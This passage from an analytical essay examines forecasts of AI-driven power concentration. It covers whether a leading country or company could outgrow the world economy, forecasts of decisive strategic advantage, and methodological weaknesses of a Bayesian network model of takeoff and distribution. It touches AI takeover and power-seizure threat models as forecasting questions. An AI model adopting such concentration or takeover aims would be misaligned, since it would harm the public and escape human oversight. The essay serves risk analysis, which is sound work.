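Trade changes this, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would therefore need to start with more than half of world output to stay ahead. The country that leads in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would bring the United States to about 70 percent. Such a country might then have to give up some trade to stay ahead,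 but the temporary loss of output would matter little if its economy were doubling every few weeks.

Forethought is most convinced by the objection that others would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so foreign factories would build many of the new machines. The leading country would probably need a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading if it were to outgrow the rest of the world. A bloc of allies might make such an effort against authoritarian rivals by extending today's chip controls, and a small group that had seized power might also try to stop the spread.

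A single company would find it harder still. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. Forethought's essay considers a company that acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before a rival catches up. The machinery would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in that time. Forethought estimates that doubling would take about a year in the period just after human-level AI, so reaching that total would take nine years. It adds in a later note that faster doubling is more plausible if AI has already been through an explosion in software. Forethought concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but is unlikely to.

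Copying, secrecy and transfer help determine both whether AI stays distributed and whether a leader can turn its lead into dominance. A forecaster who multiplies the probability that AI becomes concentrated by the probability that the leader then becomes dominant, as if the two were independent, will underestimate the risk. If followers can't copy the leader's AI, they probably can't copy its factories either.

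### Forecasts of concentration

Few of the forecasts in this debate are about concentration itself. Hanson gave a chance of less than 1 percent to a sudden leap by a single AI, and Kokotajlo gave a chance of at least 30 percent to a decisive strategic advantage in a gradual takeoff. These are different events, and AI could become concentrated without either of them.

Other writers give a judgement without a number. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) says there is a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very damaging outcome, that human-level AI will radically concentrate the world economy. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* argues that an intelligence explosion could give one developer a huge advantage in capability. MTAIR's network deliberately leaves out this direct link between an intelligence explosion and concentration.

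Sytsma's simulation results are shares of parameter combinations, not probabilities. Sytsma also drew each parameter independently of the others. If rapid self-improvement tends to go with slow copying, perhaps because they share a cause, independent sampling underweights cases where both happen.

Surveys and prediction markets have focused on dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that most forecasting methods mainly predict when AI will demonstrate a capability, and that fewer deal directly with its deployment or effect on society. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

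A market on concentration would have further problems. Its organisers would need a question they can settle without argument, such as whether the third-best developer will be within six months of the best on the ECI on a given date. The answer would be useful, but it wouldn't cover unreleased models or who controls the AI. Traders would also have to tie up their money for years, and if there were few of them, an AI company could afford to move the price.

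More discussion might not settle the matter. In one tournament, expert forecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate.

### Weaknesses of the method

The most obvious weakness of yes-or-no nodes is that they don't record size. A jump worth three months of progress and one worth ten years both count as "yes". Whether AI is distributed is just as hard to answer with a yes or no. In May 2026, seven developers were within about eight months of the best score. Someone worried about a single company seizing power would call that distributed, but someone who wanted ordinary countries to have a say might not. Martin and Eth planned to treat the growth rate as a continuous quantity with a wide range of possible values, but they did not plan to do the same for the outcome it affects. RAND's model avoids this problem by tracking the size of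 each gap.

The estimate also depends on the date it is for. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* says only that AI will probably not be distributed "initially" after a jump, and the worked example gave distribution a 10 percent chance in that case. If the estimate is for a year after the jump, and followers have caught up by then after half of all jumps, both totals rise by 8 points, to 59.6 percent for a slow takeoff and 46.8 percent for a fast one. This rise is more than half the size of the effect of takeoff speed in the first version of the example.

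When factors overlap, a forecaster can count the same evidence twice. Secret methods are hard to copy, so evidence of secrecy also bears on imitation and transfer. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds of AI staying distributed, then learns that the leading developer has stopped publishing its methods. If this halves the odds, the probability falls to 33 percent. If the forecaster counts the same fact again under imitation and halves the odds a second time, the probability falls to 20 percent.

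The rule for combining the factors can matter more than any of the inputs. Suppose there are seven independent factors, each with an even chance of favouring distribution. The chance that AI stays distributed is 0.8 percent if all seven must be favourable, and 99.2 percent if one is enough. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the same problem with AI takeover, which some researchers treat as something that happens only if a series of conditions holds, and others as the default unless people prevent it. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* suspected that the "multiple-stage fallacy" explained much of a disagreement over Carlsmith's estimate. The fallacy is to split an event into many steps, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them into a very small number.

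The worked example assumes a 50 percent chance that AI stays distributed when one group of factors is favourable and the other isn't. If one unfavourable group were enough to make concentration likely, that chance might be only 10 percent, and the estimate for a slow takeoff without a jump would fall from 62 to 44 percent. If one favourable group were enough for a 90 percent chance of distribution, the estimate would rise to 80 percent. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between these rules, even though the choice can change the estimate by 36 points.

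Combined estimates may be most useful for locating disagreements. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the example of old oil platforms off the Californian coast. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with them. After a model helped them focus on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the same plan. The comparison is limited because they could study the platforms, whereas nobody can yet observe a world with high-level machine intelligence.

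Finally, a Bayesian network can't contain loops, so this one has no arrow from distribution back to speed, even though the number of projects seems to affect the pace. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a takeoff with four laboratories takes about half as long as one with two. Concentration could therefore slow the takeoff and give the remaining followers more time.

With the numbers in the first example, this loop would hardly change the estimate. If fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, AI is distributed in 45.2 percent of cases. If the takeoff is instead always fast when AI is distributed and always slow when it is concentrated, AI is distributed 45.7 percent of the time in the long run. But this calculation lets AI become distributed again as soon as the pace drops, which may be wrong. If one project bought or shut down its rivals during a single fast year,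 AI would remain concentrated however slow the following years were. Splitting each node by year, so that distribution in one year affects speed in the next, would allow for this, but it would require estimating many more probabilities.
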